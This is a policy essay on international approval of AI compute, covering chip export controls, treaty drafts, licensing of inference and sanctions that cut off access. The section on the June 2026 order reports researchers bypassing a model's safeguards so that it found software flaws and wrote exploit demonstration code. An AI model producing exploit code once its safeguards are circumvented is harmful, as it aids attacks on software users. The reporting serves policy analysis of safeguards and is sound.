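In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised sales of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to each of two companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. It announced security and reporting requirements, which addressed a real worry that China might get access to the chips. Both countries had also agreed to invest in the United States.

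Officials then considered making such bargains a general rule. Draft regulations would have required American permission for almost every export of AI chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026). Karen Freifeld of Reuters reported that, for exports of 200,000 chips or more, officials drafting the rules considered requiring the foreign country to invest in American data centres or give security guarantees. For purchases of up to 100,000 chips, the buyer's government would have had to give assurances to Washington.

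Commerce withdrew the draft on 13 March 2026, and an official called the discussions preliminary. The November rule took a different approach, and Morrison Foerster's list of its main changes does not include an investment requirement. The rule does require licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on to China. Qualifying buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt, provided the exporter reports the sale. A Brazilian cloud company may have to wait for a licence while an American competitor in the same city does not. American owners may be easier to supervise, but the exemption also gives them a commercial advantage.

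A government can suspend an entire export control as part of a diplomatic deal. In 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its restrictions on listed companies to firms that those companies owned, because a listed company could otherwise buy through a subsidiary. Weeks later, BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) put the change on hold. The subsidiaries posed no less risk than before, but the United States agreed to the suspension as part of a trade truce in which China also eased its controls on rare earths.

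The administration defends H200 sales to China by arguing that the chip is a generation behind Nvidia's main chips, and that selling it keeps Chinese firms dependent on American technology and gives them less reason to develop alternatives. BIS says its rule added substantial security requirements and that it has been open with Congress about approvals and rejections. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after the November rule that "the proper chip restrictions are in place".

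The argument about dependence is a security argument that could justify a sale without any payment, though it is contestable because the same chips also help Chinese firms train better models. The administration can reasonably add that a president has to weigh trade, diplomacy and security together, and a national government answers to its voters for that choice. An international approval body would have no such justification for asking Brazil to invest in an American data centre before allowing a Brazilian training run.

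### How other reviewers gained wider powers

Chip licensing has also grown in scope. The controls of October 2022 focused on chips and chipmaking equipment going to China. In November 2023 they expanded to cover companies headquartered in China, wherever those companies operated. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated this in May. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have added a worldwide system and controls on the parameters of some AI models, but the Trump administration declined to enforce it. The November 2026 rule formally removed most of it and added the controls on remote access.

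Much of this growth served the original purpose. Renting a chip gives a Chinese developer much the same computing power as buying it, and the chairman of a congressional committee welcomed the November rule as closing a loophole (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). It is more worrying that the rule gives one person, the Commerce secretary, wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards, according to Wang's *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting* (2026).

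The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) moved much further from its original mandate. President Ford created it in 1975 mainly to monitor foreign investment. A 1988 law let the president block foreign takeovers that threatened national security, and a 2018 law extended review to some minority investments and to property near military sites. Congress made these changes openly, partly because Chinese investors had found ways around the earlier rules. But it never fully defined "national security", and it barred courts from reviewing the president's findings.

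"National security" is a vague term, and weak outside review left room for bargaining over it. In January 2025 President Biden blocked Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel as a security threat, although Japan is a close American ally. President Trump allowed it in June after Nippon promised to invest about $11 billion by 2028 and gave the government a "golden share", with a veto over decisions such as moving the headquarters or production abroad. These conditions look much like industrial policy, though a government can argue that domestic steel matters in a war.

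Courts can limit this even when they can't review the final decision. Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, sued after President Obama ordered it in 2012 to sell wind farms near a naval site in Oregon. In 2014 an appeals court ruled that the government had to show Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond. Presidents had also issued only about ten formal prohibitions by the end of 2025, though many buyers withdraw before the president decides.

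Anti-money-laundering rules grew through delegation. The G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to deal mainly with drug money. In October 2001, after the September 11 attacks, FATF added terrorist financing to its mandate and told governments to make sure terrorists couldn't misuse charities. It left governments to write the laws and decide who counted as a terrorist. It can put countries with weak controls on a public list, which makes foreign banks wary of them.

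Some governments used this international duty against their critics. In December 2020 Turkey passed a law whose title referred to financing weapons of mass destruction, but most of its articles dealt with other matters. It let the interior ministry suspend association officers whom prosecutors had charged with terrorism offences. In the same month, weeks before a general election, Ugandan authorities froze the bank accounts of two civil society networks over alleged terrorist financing. They released the accounts the following February.

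FATF hadn't ordered either action, but for years its evaluators looked much harder for governments that did too little than for those that did too much. In 2016 FATF dropped its claim that charities were "particularly vulnerable". In 2023, twenty-two years after the original standard, it told governments more clearly to restrict only organisations at real risk, in proportion to that risk.

### Powers to widen the draft AI agreements

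Both of MIRI's treaty drafts leave similar room for the mandate to widen. Their stated purpose, preventing superintelligence, is much narrower than "national security", and Scher and colleagues describe their research restrictions as narrowly targeted. But the restrictions cover both research that advances towards superintelligence and research that would make the agreement harder to verify.

The second category could become very broad. A method for training models on home computers would clearly make inspections harder. So might better encryption, cheaper chips or software that spreads a job across many small data centres, all of which have ordinary uses. Scher and colleagues expect that the restrictions may eventually expand, and the drafts allow additions to the list of dangerous AI activities. Whoever interprets "endangers verification" could therefore bring a good deal of computer science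 under review without amending the treaty.

The director-general, who leads the technical staff, can act faster by using the 30-day emergency power, which covers research limits as well as training limits. If the director-general lowered the threshold for banned training runs from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP, every run that previously needed only review would become illegal. If the change applied to jobs in progress, a university halfway through a three-month run could lose a month even if the council rejected the change.

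This emergency power is better than those many governments have, because it ends by default and only a different body can extend it. Additions to the list of dangerous activities need more care, because they could be permanent. Under the November draft, if the United States and China agreed to restrict a field in which Brazilian laboratories were ahead, Brazil could object but could not block the restriction.

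Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", though they think the present course of AI development creates more. They may be right, which would be a reason to accept some risk of abuse, but drafters can still reduce it.

### Rules that can change without growing

Fixed rules also have serious problems. After the United States set limits on chips in 2022, Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 to fall just below them. When Washington tightened the limits in 2023, Nvidia designed the H20. CoCom's rules became too broad because any member could block a revision. It didn't fully revise its computer rules between 1976 and 1984, and by then they covered some home computers.

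MIRI's FLOP limits would become outdated even faster, so officials need to be able to change the numbers quickly, but they have much less need for speed in changing what the agreement covers. A treaty could let the director-general cut a training limit by up to a factor of ten between council reviews, while requiring the full membership to approve any new category of restricted research. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, a tenfold cut would offset about 15 months of improvement. A new danger outside the existing categories could still justify a temporary pause.

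A narrow purpose helps only if someone can test a decision against it. "Preventing superintelligence" is a start, but almost any AI research might contribute to superintelligence in some way. A stronger clause would require officials to explain how a particular workload could lead to a listed danger, such as a model that automates AI research. Officials could not justify a request for investment in a data centre on those grounds.

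Expiry dates don't reliably end emergency powers. The January 2026 chip rule still cites, among its legal authorities, an executive order from August 2001 that declared a national emergency over export controls. Presidents have renewed that emergency every year since. Expiry dates work better when renewal requires a vote by a body that didn't make the original decision, as in MIRI's 30-day rule. The treaty should also forbid the director-general from reissuing the same emergency change when it expires.

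A treaty could also list grounds on which reviewers may never refuse a workload, such as a trade dispute, the applicant's political views, or a failure to invest in a member country. Nationality is harder to exclude as a ground, because an applicant's ties to an army can matter to safety. The United States bans licence fees, but its government found a way to collect 25% through a tariff. A treaty would therefore need to forbid payments and investments in any form, including those that another government department collects.

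Even if the November draft listed banned grounds for refusal, an official could hide a forbidden motive behind a permitted one or leave the application unanswered. The list would therefore do little unless the draft also set a deadline for the inspectors and required them to explain each refusal.

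## Approving inference and deployment, and when approval becomes a licence for all advanced AI

An official can review a chip sale or a training run as a single event, but a company that serves a model to the public runs inference day and night. Each user question is a small computing job. Suppose a service answers 100 million questions a day and an approval body reads one in every million. If 50 of the day's questions asked for help with a weapon, the body's staff would have about a 1 in 20,000 chance of seeing any of them.

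Reading more questions would help only if the wording revealed their purpose. A programmer who asks a model to find flaws in software may want to repair it or break into it, and the model's answer would be the same either way. Questions may also contain private information, such as patients' records or a company's code. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, required customers of its Fable 5 model to accept 30 days' storage of their data so that it could investigate misuse. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) acknowledges that this requirement hurt the company with customers. Inspectors from rival governments would probably meet much more resistance.

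A reviewer may not know who is behind a request. Sales software, coding tools and autonomous agents all send requests to models, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, so the user may be a customer of the firm that holds the account.

### Models, operators, uses and single jobs

Officials could approve inference at four levels, and each level would give them a different amount of work and power.

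| What officials approve | When they decide | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| A model | Before each new version | Harmful uses of a mostly safe model |
| An operator | When a company or data centre applies, and at renewal | Misuse by the operator's customers |
| A class of use, such as medical research | When they write or change the rules | Harmful work under a permitted label |
| A single job | All the time | Anything the wording doesn't reveal |

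A body could combine these levels. It might approve a model for general use with a block on toxin design, and license a few laboratories to use it without the block. Anthropic sells its models in a similar way. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), but Fable is for the general public and has strong safeguards. Mythos has fewer, and Anthropic offers it only to selected organisations that use it to defend computer systems.

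At this scale, only software can review individual jobs. Fable's safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that look dangerous. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many requests that are probably harmless. Even a very accurate classifier would make many mistakes. If one request in 100,000 is harmful, a classifier that catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones would block 990 harmful requests and about a million harmless ones out of every 100 million. An approval body using such a system would change its policy whenever an engineer adjusted the classifier's sensitivity, and few of the people affected would know that anyone had made a decision.

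### Slower chips instead of approved answers

Scher and colleagues would avoid most of this work by letting people keep using existing models without approval for each use. Inspectors would check only that the chips in declared facilities weren't doing forbidden training. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so a data centre with slow connections could run models but not carry out a large training run. The technical body could also limit the chips' speed or memory bandwidth, and rerun declared jobs to check that operators had described them truthfully.

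Reinforcement learning makes it harder to distinguish training from inference, because a model spends much of that training generating attempts at answers, which is inference. If inspectors can't tell what the chips are doing, the draft requires the operator to turn them off. A company's right to serve even an old model would therefore depend on how much the technical body trusted its own monitoring.

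The articles on training and chip use contain no separate procedure for releasing a new model. One would add little, because either the United States or China could keep a model trained with more than 10²² FLOP off the market by refusing to approve its training run.

Scher and colleagues admit that it is much harder to verify that an existing model isn't doing dangerous work, such as research towards superintelligence, than to verify that nobody is training a new one. They thought this was tolerable in August 2025 because models then didn't obviously seem capable enough to help much with such work. If a model could cause a catastrophe through its answers alone, or automate much of AI research, an agreement would have to control inference too, with more invasive measures, and monitoring might even become impossible.

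Their judgement about existing models soon became outdated. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) listed automated research among four severe risks that frontier AI could plausibly create in the near term. Negotiators who adopted the draft now would probably have to control some inference from the start.

### What sixteen chips can do

Anyone could keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside a declared facility. An H100 performs about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers. At half that speed, which Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic, 16 of them perform about 1.58 × 10¹⁶. The time they need for a training run is

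10²² / (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days, for 10²² FLOP, and

10²⁴ / (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 63 million seconds, or two years, for 10²⁴ FLOP.

On 16 exempt chips, a run of 10²³ FLOP would take 73 days. It would legally need approval wherever the chips were, but a determined developer could do it in an office with no inspector present. Ten such offices together could in theory finish a 10²⁴ FLOP run in about ten weeks. To prevent this, the draft counts chips networked for a shared job as one cluster and restricts research into decentralised training. The exemption is no use for training frontier models, because a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take 16 chips about a thousand years.

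The exemption is more generous for inference. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a model with about a trillion parameters if each takes one byte. A small company could therefore run a large downloaded model without anyone's permission, though only for a modest number of users. It couldn't run Fable 5, because Anthropic has not released the model's parameters.

### When a refusal becomes a ban

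In practice, approval becomes a licence for advanced AI if applicants have no adequate compute elsewhere, officials have wide discretion to refuse, and no other body can approve the job. For training, the November draft meets all three conditions in the countries that join.

A larger exemption would give applicants an alternative, but it would also undermine the limits on training. Anyone allowed to keep 1,000 H100-equivalents outside declared facilities could finish a 10²⁴ FLOP run in under 12 days. Chips in countries outside the agreement would also weaken the licence, as would better algorithms, which let small clusters do more. A safety treaty has to close these gaps to work, so its drafters can't rely on outside compute to protect applicants.

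A treaty could limit officials' discretion by setting a deadline for decisions, restricting the grounds for refusal, and requiring them to approve any workload that meets published tests. Officials would still need to judge new dangers, but they could do so when they revise the tests, before they know which company will benefit. A body that checks applications against published rules would still issue licences, though it would have fewer chances to favour anyone.

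Adding another approver helps an applicant only if either one can approve the request alone. The two sets of inspectors in the November draft don't help, because both must agree. If applicants could choose between several accredited bodies, they might pick the most lenient. Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests that a government could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers. Random assignment would prevent this, but leave developers without an alternative if their evaluator were unfair.

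For inference, the draft works more like a licence for data centres. An approved facility could run old models for customers without submitting each job for approval. Countries outside the agreement could rent its monitored chips over the internet, but Scher and colleagues suggest that members could end this access, or even ban those countries from using AI models remotely. The approval body would then decide which countries could use most of the world's advanced AI.

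### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government imposed a licence on two AI models without controlling the chips they ran on. An executive order on 2 June created a voluntary scheme for developers to give officials access to new models for up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June.

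Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. An administration official said in Axios' *Scoop* that officials had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff, could use either model. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

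The official told Axios that the models had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own security, which might take a few weeks. The letter cited the risk of use by foreign military intelligence services. There were also concerns that a group linked to China might reach Mythos through the bypass, according to anonymous sources in The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. InfoQ (2026) reported that White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the administration wanted Anthropic to fix the problem and return Fable to general release as soon as possible.

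Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially stop all new frontier model releases. It later tested eight other models, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, and all of them could write the same demonstration code.

Those tests are good evidence that this technique added little danger. They can't rule out that someone could have extended it to reach Mythos's stronger abilities, and that possibility could have justified a short pause. But they make a worldwide ban on foreign users much harder to justify, especially since weaker models with the same ability stayed on sale.

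The order went through fewer checks than an ordinary chip sale. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that other departments hadn't reviewed it because this type of letter didn't require their approval, according to S&P Global (2026). The chief executive of Amazon, which also develops AI models, had reportedly raised the problem with the White House. Kessler said the government had evaluated the risk itself and that a phone call had not prompted the order.

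The legal basis was also doubtful. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One of the rules in the letter covers military intelligence users in particular countries, but the order applied to foreigners from all countries. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a user receives only the model's answers, not its parameters or code. The essay also considers a theory, not used in the letter, that some individual answers could count as controlled technology. Licensing would then apply to single jobs instead of the model.

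Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. A customer, the legal technology company Legion, went to court on 23 June because its Canadian staff had lost access. A developer that depends on its regulator's goodwill may not want to challenge a bad decision, so its users need a way to challenge it themselves.

Anthropic's earlier dispute with the government made the order look less impartial. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused contract terms that would have allowed any lawful use of its models. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that some observers saw the June order as further punishment. Others said that Anthropic had invited it by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. Neither view is easy to prove, because the letter explained so little.

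### How access returned

On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of trusted partners, all American. The group consisted of more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The department lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Foreign partners still had to wait for Mythos while Anthropic discussed wider access with the government.

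In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. The department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). An order about two models therefore led to lasting obligations for their successors. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but wrongly blocks routine coding requests more often.

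OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, without any published order. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary process. A developer that expects an export ban if it refuses the voluntary review has a strong reason to treat the review as compulsory.

Outside the United States, the shutdown confirmed fears about relying on American AI. According to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it within days. The G7 countries discussed a scheme to give trusted partners access to the most capable models. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* describes the suspension as a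 "kill switch" that had become real. Christakis disagrees in *The Anthropic episode*, arguing that nobody should read the order as a deliberate move against Europe or other allies. He may be right about the motive, but a European hospital or bank would have lost access regardless.

Some foreign users had alternatives. Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, and American export controls can't restrict them. Customers could also switch to older Claude models or to OpenAI's. The order was therefore far from a licence for all advanced AI. But officials could control these two models almost completely through a single company, because nobody else had the parameters. The same order would have achieved very little against a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

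A single case under American law shows that officials can stop a model within hours of a decision, and that a restriction on some users can cut off all of them. We can't infer from it how often an international body would do the same. The Commerce Department could give orders directly to an American company without another country's vote. A council with European members would have heard about the harm to Europe, though it might also have reacted too slowly to a real emergency. Any body that approved users by country would have the same problem checking nationality.

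### Proposals for a power to block deployment

Within a few weeks of the order, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published proposals for outside testing of frontier models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares each proposal to the regulator it was modelled on. Dario Amodei of Anthropic chose the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind chose FINRA, which the American securities industry funds to regulate itself under federal oversight. Sam Altman of OpenAI chose the IAEA.

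| Proposal | Who reviews | Power to block a model |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order of 2 June | US government | None, and developers may decline the review |
| OpenAI's June document | An evaluator | None |
| Anthropic | Independent evaluators, then a federal agency | Yes, with several options for limiting it |
| Hassabis | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | Not at first, though reviews could become a condition of selling |
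| Altman | A US-led international forum | Indirect, through access to models and markets |

The entry for OpenAI's document relies on the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which identifies the power to block as the sharpest difference from Anthropic's plan. Altman's forum would be the closest to an international approval body, since it would certify countries as well as companies. But the United States would lead it, so it would do little to reassure governments that had just lost access to Mythos.

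Anthropic's framework has the most detailed rules. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The compute threshold is ten times the level where MIRI's ban would begin, so the university's protein model would be exempt. A dangerous model from a smaller company could also be exempt, because at MIRI's price of about $1 million per 10²⁴ FLOP, a start-up could train a 10²⁶ FLOP model for about $100 million, well below the spending threshold. Anthropic accepts that a threshold based on capabilities may become necessary as training gets more efficient.

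The agency could act if a developer failed to publish the required reports, if its evaluator was biased or unqualified, or if the evaluator didn't get enough time or access. It could also act if the developer's risk assessment or the evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. It could then seek fines, stop the developer from deploying more models or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

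Anthropic suggests several ways lawmakers could limit these powers. They could require the agency to win a lawsuit before imposing a penalty. In emergencies, the agency could impose temporary restrictions, which would lapse unless a court upheld them. Lawmakers could also bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. Developers of equally capable models would face the same standards and could get a quick court review.

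Together, those limits would probably have made the June order unlawful. Amazon's report was neither Anthropic's own risk assessment nor an independent evaluation, and officials would have had to explain why other models with the same ability stayed on sale. The limits would have protected the company that wrote them. They could also leave the public exposed if an intelligence agency discovered an attack in progress and had to wait for an evaluator to agree. Lawmakers could instead let the agency act on its own evidence for a few days, then require it to show that evidence to a judge.

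Critics fear that such rules would entrench the largest companies, which already have the lawyers and security staff to comply. Anthropic's revenue and spending thresholds reduce this problem by exempting most start-ups. Requiring every developer to get certified would make it much worse.

Laws about deployment also do little to control what a company does with a model before releasing it. Chatham House notes that restrictions just before release don't slow development at the frontier, and a laboratory could use an unreleased model to help build the next one. Anthropic would require developers to report on substantially riskier models they use internally, but its proposed remedies mostly concern deployment. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* suggests that a government willing to block models could go on to prohibit companies from fully automating AI development. An approval body that monitored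 all large clusters could enforce such a ban, because it could shut off the chips a laboratory used for its own research as easily as those that served the public.

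## Cutting off access as a sanction

An approval body that can shut off a laboratory's chips to stop dangerous research could also shut them off to punish its government for something unrelated. Refusing a workload stops one project, but cutting off a country stops all of its projects, including those the body has already approved, and hospitals and schools may lose services they rely on.

### Where the power to exclude comes from

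*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) traces this power to the way economic networks grow. New users tend to join the service that most others already use, so activity gathers around a few hubs. A rival is of little use until many people switch to it, so it is hard for anyone to leave a hub alone. A government with legal authority over the hub, and domestic agencies able to use that authority, can then spy on users or shut some of them out. Farrell and Newman call the power to shut users out the chokepoint effect.

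One of the main examples is Swift, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment instructions between banks. It had about 500 users in 22 countries in 1977 and some 11,000 in more than 200 countries by 2016. In 1997 the European Commission ruled that Swift held a monopoly and had to follow an open access model. The rule made admission fairer, but it also led even more institutions to depend on Swift, which made exclusion a more powerful sanction.

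The world oil market has too many sellers for any government to control supply at a single point. The AI chip market is more like Swift, because so few companies can make the chips. A safety treaty would go further and create a hub by law, by forbidding large clusters anywhere else.

### Exclusion in the AI proposals

In the draft by Scher and colleagues, sales of AI chips to member countries have a presumption of approval, and sales to everyone else have a presumption of denial. The September draft on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies also reserves chips for members. The commentary on both drafts describes access to chips as an incentive to join, and a ban on remote use as a measure that could be added later.

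The November draft also covers ordinary chips, because it defines any chip made with a 28-nanometre process or better as advanced. This includes the processors in modern phones. Members could sell these chips to non-members only with the technical body's authorisation. A country outside the superintelligence agreement might therefore need permission to buy chips for medical scanners.

Members can lose access too. If the council finds a violation, it may call for sanctions or require the offender to give up AI hardware. Inspectors may also install devices that let the council disable chips remotely when it can't verify compliance. But the council finds violations only by consensus, so either the United States or China could block a finding against itself. A member that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters.

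These grounds all concern the agreement itself, but Forethought's plan for an Intelsat for AGI includes others too. Under its draft treaty, a country must avoid unapproved frontier training, as well as cyberattacks and "other aggressive action" against members, to stay in good standing and so keep its AI-related trade. A cyberattack that steals a model is plainly a safety matter, but a border clash may not be, and the treaty doesn't define aggression.

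The conditions for regaining access usually show why a country was excluded. An exclusion that ends when the country opens its data centres to inspectors enforces the safety agreement, while one that ends only when the country withdraws its troops or drops a court case serves some other aim, even if that aim is good.

### Iran, Russia and the International Criminal Court

| Cut-off | Legal basis | Who decided | Warning |
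|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA aid to Iran, 2007 | UN Security Council resolution | IAEA Board, by consensus | Under a month for some projects |
| Iranian banks, 2012 | EU sanctions law | EU governments | Two days |
| Iranian banks, 2018 | None in EU law | Swift, under American pressure | About six months |
| Russian banks, 2022 | EU sanctions law | EU governments | 11 days |
| Russian institutes at CERN, 2024 | Expiry of an agreement | CERN Council | Almost a year |
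| Court prosecutor's email, 2025 | US executive order | Unclear | Unclear |

The IAEA case is the closest to a safety exclusion, because the same agency supplied the technology and inspected its use. On 23 December 2006, a Security Council resolution imposed sanctions on Iran for enriching uranium and limited the agency's technical aid mainly to food, agriculture, medicine, safety and other humanitarian purposes. IAEA's *Cooperation between the Islamic Republic of Iran and the Agency* (2007) reviewed the agency's projects in Iran in light of the resolution. Dawn's *IAEA suspends N-aid projects in Iran* (2007) reported that the agency had already shelved some projects in January, while a bloc of developing countries resisted Western calls for deep cuts.

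The IAEA Board approved the cuts to Iran's technical aid on 8 March 2007. UN News' *In nuclear dispute with Iran UN atomic watchdog suspends 22 technical aid* (2007) counted 22 suspended projects. According to DW's *IAEA Cuts Aid to Iran* (2007), ten of 55 projects stopped, 12 could go ahead only in part after case-by-case screening, and 33 continued. Jahn's *UN Nuclear Agency Suspends Iran Aid* (2007) reported that only North Korea and Iraq had received this punishment before. Iran kept enriching uranium and announced in April that it had reached industrial scale.

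Swift has cut off Iranian banks twice. The first time, Swift (2012) announced on 15 March 2012 that an EU decision required it to stop serving banks under European sanctions. The cut-off took effect that Saturday, according to Finextra's *In unprecedented step, Swift cuts off Iranian banks*. A US Senate committee had recently backed a measure to punish Swift if it kept serving Iran. Many of the banks returned in January 2016, after Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme.

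In May 2018 the United States abandoned that deal. According to a memo for US policymakers by the Washington advocacy group FDD (2018), the Treasury gave Swift until 4 November to remove the banks again or face sanctions. The EU objected, but Swift suspended some of the banks anyway. Swift says that it has no authority to make sanctions decisions and that, as a Belgian company, it follows EU law. It calls the 2018 suspension an isolated step to protect the stability of the financial system. Farrell and Newman attribute the suspension to the American threat. Under either explanation, the banks lost access without an order from the EU, whose law Swift says it follows.

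EU law required Swift to disconnect seven Russian institutions on 12 March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, and more in June (Swift, 2022). The EU was still adding banks to the list of disconnected institutions in 2025 because the war had not ended.

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, also responded to the war. Its Council, which represents the member governments, suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022 and decided in December 2023 not to renew a five-year cooperation agreement with Russia, which ended on 30 November 2024. Such agreements renew automatically unless one side gives written notice at least six months before they expire (CERN, 2023). Moscow criticised the decision (World Nuclear News, *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow*).

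CERN treated scientists according to their employer, so Russians employed by institutions elsewhere could stay. People from Russian institutes who already held CERN passes in the spring and summer of 2022 could keep working until the agreement ended, but CERN issued no new passes, according to Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024). In September 2024, about 500 scientists had ties to Russian institutes (The Moscow Times' *Some 500 Scientists to Be Impacted When Europe Lab CERN Cuts Russia* (2024)). By the agreement's last week, fewer than 350 did, and most of them didn't live in Geneva (The Swiss Times' *Cern ends cooperation with institutes from Russia and Belarus* (2024)). CERN made an exception for one nuclear physics laboratory, which Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine, CERN ceases* (2024) describes as a focus of hope and controversy.

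In February 2025 the US government sanctioned Karim Khan, prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after the Court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the Court, and that it had been in contact with the Court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's disconnection. Both statements can be true, because Khan could have lost his email while the rest of the Court kept its services. Microsoft didn't explain publicly who had decided to disconnect him. By October the Court reportedly planned to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package.

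### How often sanctions change behaviour

The best-known count of successful sanctions comes from Gary Hufbauer and colleagues, who examined 204 episodes, mostly from the twentieth century, and in 2007 judged 34% at least partly successful. About half succeeded when the aim was a modest change of policy, but under a third when it was a change of government. Robert Pape had re-examined the 40 successes among the 115 cases in an earlier edition of the study and accepted only five, a success rate of about 4%. In the others, he thought that force had decided the outcome, that the target hadn't really given in, or that the case didn't belong in the count.

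Studies of this kind also miss threats that work. Suppose governments threaten 100 countries, 40 give in immediately, and 20 of the remaining 60 give in after sanctions begin. A study of imposed sanctions would report a success rate of 33%, although the policy worked in 60 of the 100 cases. Sanctions can also look more effective than they are, because governments may choose targets they expect to give in. The six cut-offs above are even weaker evidence about frequency, since they are well known partly for being unusual.

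Even a clear success is hard to attribute to one measure. Iran's foreign minister treated sanctions relief as essential to the nuclear deal, and lifting the Swift ban was an important part of that relief. But Iran also faced an oil embargo and had elected a more conciliatory president.

For an AI agreement, changing a government's mind may matter less than limiting what it can do. A country without chips can't do a frontier training run, whatever its government thinks of the treaty. Thomas Biersteker and colleagues found that targeted UN sanctions changed the target's behaviour in only about 10% of episodes but constrained the target in more than a quarter. None of these studies covers a product as scarce as AI chips, so their averages are a poor guide to how well cutting off chips would work.

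### Bystanders, rivals and hidden chips

Exclusion often hurts people who had no part in the dispute. Sanctions on Iran exempted medicines, but many foreign banks refused to handle payments for them because they feared American penalties. A cloud company might similarly drop every customer in a sanctioned country, including a hospital with a valid exemption.

The threat of exclusion also encourages countries to build alternatives. Russia began building its own payment messaging system in 2014, when Western politicians discussed removing it from Swift. Farrell and Newman write that an American ban on supplying the Chinese company ZTE led Beijing to work harder on making its own chips. They expect the greatest danger to American control to come from allies, who have more influence over the hubs. But alternatives are still difficult to build. European governments created a channel for trade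 with Iran in 2019, but it completed only one transaction before they closed it in 2023.

A rival payment system mostly weakens future sanctions, but a rival supply of AI chips would also weaken the safety agreement itself, because inspectors couldn't track those chips from the factory.

Member countries would have a reason to hide some chips in case they are cut off. Suppose a government values a secret reserve at 100 if it is cut off, and would lose 300 if inspectors found the reserve. If the chance of discovery is 10%, the expected loss is 30, so hiding chips is worthwhile only if the government thinks the chance of a cut-off is above 30%. A government that obeys the rules and trusts the approval body will think a cut-off is far less likely than that. But if members can also exclude it over a war or a trade dispute, it may reasonably decide that obeying the rules isn't enough protection.

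Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents but are unsure about one with 1,000. Even the smaller site would be large enough for a banned training run. Cutting off access for unrelated reasons could therefore lead to the secret clusters that the agreement exists to prevent.

### Safeguards

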